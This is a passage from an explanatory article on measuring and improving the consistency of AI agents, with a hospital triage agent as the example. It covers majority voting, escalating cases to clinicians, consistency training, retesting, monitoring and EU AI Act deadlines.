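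For this reason, Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score and treat any deterioration in it as a violation of a separate, hard constraint. The triage agent should likewise have to pass the severe-failure test no matter how good its average is.

### Clearer instructions and fixed settings

When an agent fails the test, the hospital should keep it out of use, or have clinicians make every decision, while staff look for the cause. Vague instructions are the easiest cause to fix. If the instructions classify "serious" chest pain as an emergency without defining "serious", the agent may classify a dull ache as serious in one run and not in another. The hospital could replace "serious" with an explicit criterion, such as pain that lasts more than 15 minutes.

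Explicit criteria can reduce both run-to-run variability and case-to-case inconsistency. They don't help much with patients close to the new cutoff, such as one who isn't sure whether the pain lasted 14 minutes or 16. A badly chosen criterion also makes the agent consistently wrong.

Removing ambiguity may help less than expected. When Rabanser and colleagues left out the 24 airline tasks with wrong answers or ambiguous instructions, the agents' accuracy improved considerably, but their consistency did not reliably improve. This is only indirect evidence, because they removed the tasks instead of rewriting them.

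Deterministic serving or a fixed seed makes a decision repeatable, which helps a patient who complains or an auditor who wants to reproduce it. But it doesn't make the decision less arbitrary, and similar patients may still get different answers.

After this fix, repeated runs will show no reversals, so the tester can no longer use them to measure how arbitrary a decision is. The tester has to apply the limit to neutral variants instead, and also to several seeds if the agent uses one.

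### Majority voting

The hospital could run the agent five times on each patient and use the most common decision. For a decision with two options, if p is the chance that one run is right, the chance that at least three of five are right is

10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

| One run is right | A vote of five is right | Two single runs disagree | Two votes disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99% | 18% | 2% |
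| 70% | 84% | 42% | 27% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 30% | 16% | 42% | 27% |
| 10% | 1% | 18% | 2% |

Voting makes the agent more consistent whether it is usually right or usually wrong. If half the cases are in the 70% row and half in the 30% row, overall accuracy stays at 50%, but patients in the 30% row now get the wrong decision 84% of the time instead of 70%. Voting also doesn't make the agent more consistent on an evenly split case, and it costs five times as much.

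Using several agents instead of several runs may not solve the problem. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents that shared a model often failed together, so their votes were not independent.

For triage, the hospital could run the agent five times on each patient and take the most cautious decision instead of the most common. An agent that underrates a particular emergency 10% of the time would then underrate it in only one of 100,000 such patients. But if it sends a patient with a cold to the emergency department 10% of the time, five runs would raise that rate to 41%.

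An agent that books appointments or prescribes medicines should only propose an action in each run, then carry out the winning action after the vote. If it acted in every run, five runs could book the same patient five appointments.

### Sending disagreements to a person

Another option is to run the agent several times on each case and send the case to a clinician if the decisions differ. This leaves borderline cases to someone who can examine the patient or ask questions, but the clinician won't see cases where the agent makes the same error every time.

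Suppose that out of 1,000 cases, the agent is always right on 850, always wrong on 50 and right half the time on the other 100. If the clinician decides every case correctly, the results are:

| Runs per case | Cases sent to the clinician | Errors that remain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100 |
| 2 | 50 | 75 |
| 5 | 94 | 53 |

However many runs the hospital adds, the 50 stable errors remain.

The hospital should therefore also send the clinician a random sample of the unanimous decisions. The clinician should decide each case before seeing the agent's answers, so agreement between runs doesn't influence the review.

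### Training for consistency

A developer with access to the model can train it to treat equivalent questions alike. Prabhune and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 1B, a very small open model, this way, using pairs of real questions about jobs and investments. The questions in each pair differed only in the gender of the person asking.

They used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning. The training software generates several answers to the questions in a group, gives each answer a reward and compares it with the group's average. It then adjusts the model so that answers with above-average rewards become more likely. Prabhune and colleagues set the reward as

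reward = α × information + β × stability

where α and β add up to 1. They measured information by the entropy of the text, which is higher when an answer uses a wider and more even mix of symbols. Stability was highest when the answers to the two questions had the same entropy.

| Questions | Entropy before training (men, women) | Entropy after training (men, women) |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 4.56, 4.62 (p = 0.07) | 4.56, 4.56 (p = 0.84) |
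| Investments | 4.35, 4.56 (p = 0.16) | 4.45, 4.48 (p = 0.72) |

The gaps narrowed after training, but neither was significant at the 5% level before it. Prabhune and colleagues also published tests of 51 individual questions. Three questions showed a significant difference before training and two did after. Chance alone would produce two or three. The two after training were finance questions that had shown no significant difference before.

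Entropy is also a poor measure of whether two people got the same advice. "Take the job, not the pension" and "Take the pension, not the job" contain the same letters and words, so they have the same entropy. Prabhune and colleagues acknowledge that entropy may not capture everything users mean by consistency, and that larger models may respond differently.

Their reward has no term for correctness because they wanted a method for advice with no agreed right answer. If a developer used it for triage, a model that sent two heart attack patients home would get the full reward for stability, and training could entrench the mistake. A safer reward would also depend on whether the decision was correct, and the training cases would include contrast variants so that the model doesn't learn to ignore facts that matter.

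### Retesting after a change

A test result applies only to the system tested. Pan and colleagues recommend documenting every change of model, prompt, tool, policy or workflow and retesting whatever it affects. If the hospital adopts a new model, it should repeat the whole test. After a small edit to the instructions, it might run a shorter test of average consistency, but it should repeat the severe-failure test in full, since a few words can change an agent's whole trajectory.

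Retests need some new cases, because developers tend to fix the faults that the old ones revealed. The number of retests also needs a limit. An agent with a true failure rate of 0.8% has a 5% chance of passing the 373-run test. If its supplier tests it five times, making only a trivial edit before each test, its chance of passing at least once is 23%. A supplier should have to identify the cause of a failure and show what it changed before retesting.

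### Monitoring live cases

The hospital can monitor the agent by picking 100 recent patients at random each week and rerunning the agent on their original records in a copy of the system. If 3% of decisions normally change, eight or more changes in a week would occur by chance about once every two years. If the rate rose to 10%, an alarm set at eight changes would go off in 79% of weeks.

Rerunning cases doesn't reveal errors the agent makes every time, and 100 cases a week are too few to catch rare severe failures promptly. The hospital also needs to record how often clinicians override the agent, along with every complaint and injury. Pan and colleagues recommend a response that grows with the danger, from extra logging to requiring human approval to disconnecting the agent from other systems.

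Incident counts mean little without the number of decisions made. Pan and colleagues illustrate this with self-driving cars that companies tested in California from December 2017 to November 2019. Waymo's cars left autonomous mode 224 times and Zoox's 58 times. But Waymo's cars drove much further, so their rate was 0.083 per 1,000 miles, compared with 0.593 for Zoox.

### What a test report must record

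Pan and colleagues summarise the evidence on those cars under seven headings and suggest using the same ones for AI agents. For the triage agent, a report could record the following:

| Heading | What to record |
|---|---|
| Intended function | The four levels of care, and who acts on the agent's decision |
| Operating conditions | The types of patient, model version, instructions, tools, temperature, seed and server settings |
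| Definition of failure | The reversals that count as harmful, the limits, and the date on which the hospital set them |
| Measures | Reversals between runs, the effect of each neutral variant, results on contrast variants, and severe failures, all with margins of error |
| Test evidence | The source of the cases, the experts' labels and disputes, the number and dates of runs, refusals and timeouts, the error rates of any model judge, the clinicians' results, and earlier failed tests |
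| Monitoring | The size of the weekly sample, the alarm level, and the person who responds |
| Limits of the evidence | Groups of patients that the test left out, and changes that require a new test |

The hospital should keep the full record of every run, so that someone else can recalculate the scores.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act requires "high-risk" systems to have appropriate levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to "perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle", according to the European Commission's *Article 15* page. They must also be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies. Suppliers must declare the level of accuracy, and how they measured it, in the instructions for use.

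Article 15 sets no maximum reversal rate and doesn't mention repeated runs. An agent that is 80% accurate every month arguably performs consistently on accuracy, even if it often reverses its decisions on individual patients. The requirement to be resilient to inconsistencies is a stronger legal basis for a consistency test, but it sets no numerical limit either. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) also identifies shortcomings in the Act's provisions on robustness.

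These duties were due to start for many systems in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed them. The official text on EUR-Lex sets one start date for uses listed in Annex III of the Act and another for AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices.

| High-risk use | Where the Act covers it | Duties start |
|---|---|---|
| Triage of emergency patients | Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
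| AI that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, if the device needs an outside assessment | Annex I | 2 August 2028 |
| Helping a court to research or interpret facts and law, or to apply the law to a case | Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| Filtering job applications or evaluating candidates | Annex III | 2 December 2027 |

A triage agent can fall under both annexes, so planning for the earlier date is safer. The Annex III entry for courts also covers similar uses in arbitration and other dispute resolution. The entry for employment also covers promotion and dismissal decisions.

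Systems already on the market when the duties start are exempt unless their design later changes significantly. A hiring agent that an employer buys in 2027 could therefore stay exempt for years. That may depend on whether replacing its underlying model counts as a significant change. High-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not their design changes.

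The duties may also become narrower for medical devices. The Omnibus allows the Commission to limit requirements, including those in Article 15, where medical device law already gives equal or better protection. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify these limits.

The Omnibus gives late technical standards as one reason for the postponement. A supplier that follows an official harmonised standard is legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. Without a standard for repeated decisions, a supplier has to choose its own measure of consistency and be ready to defend it.
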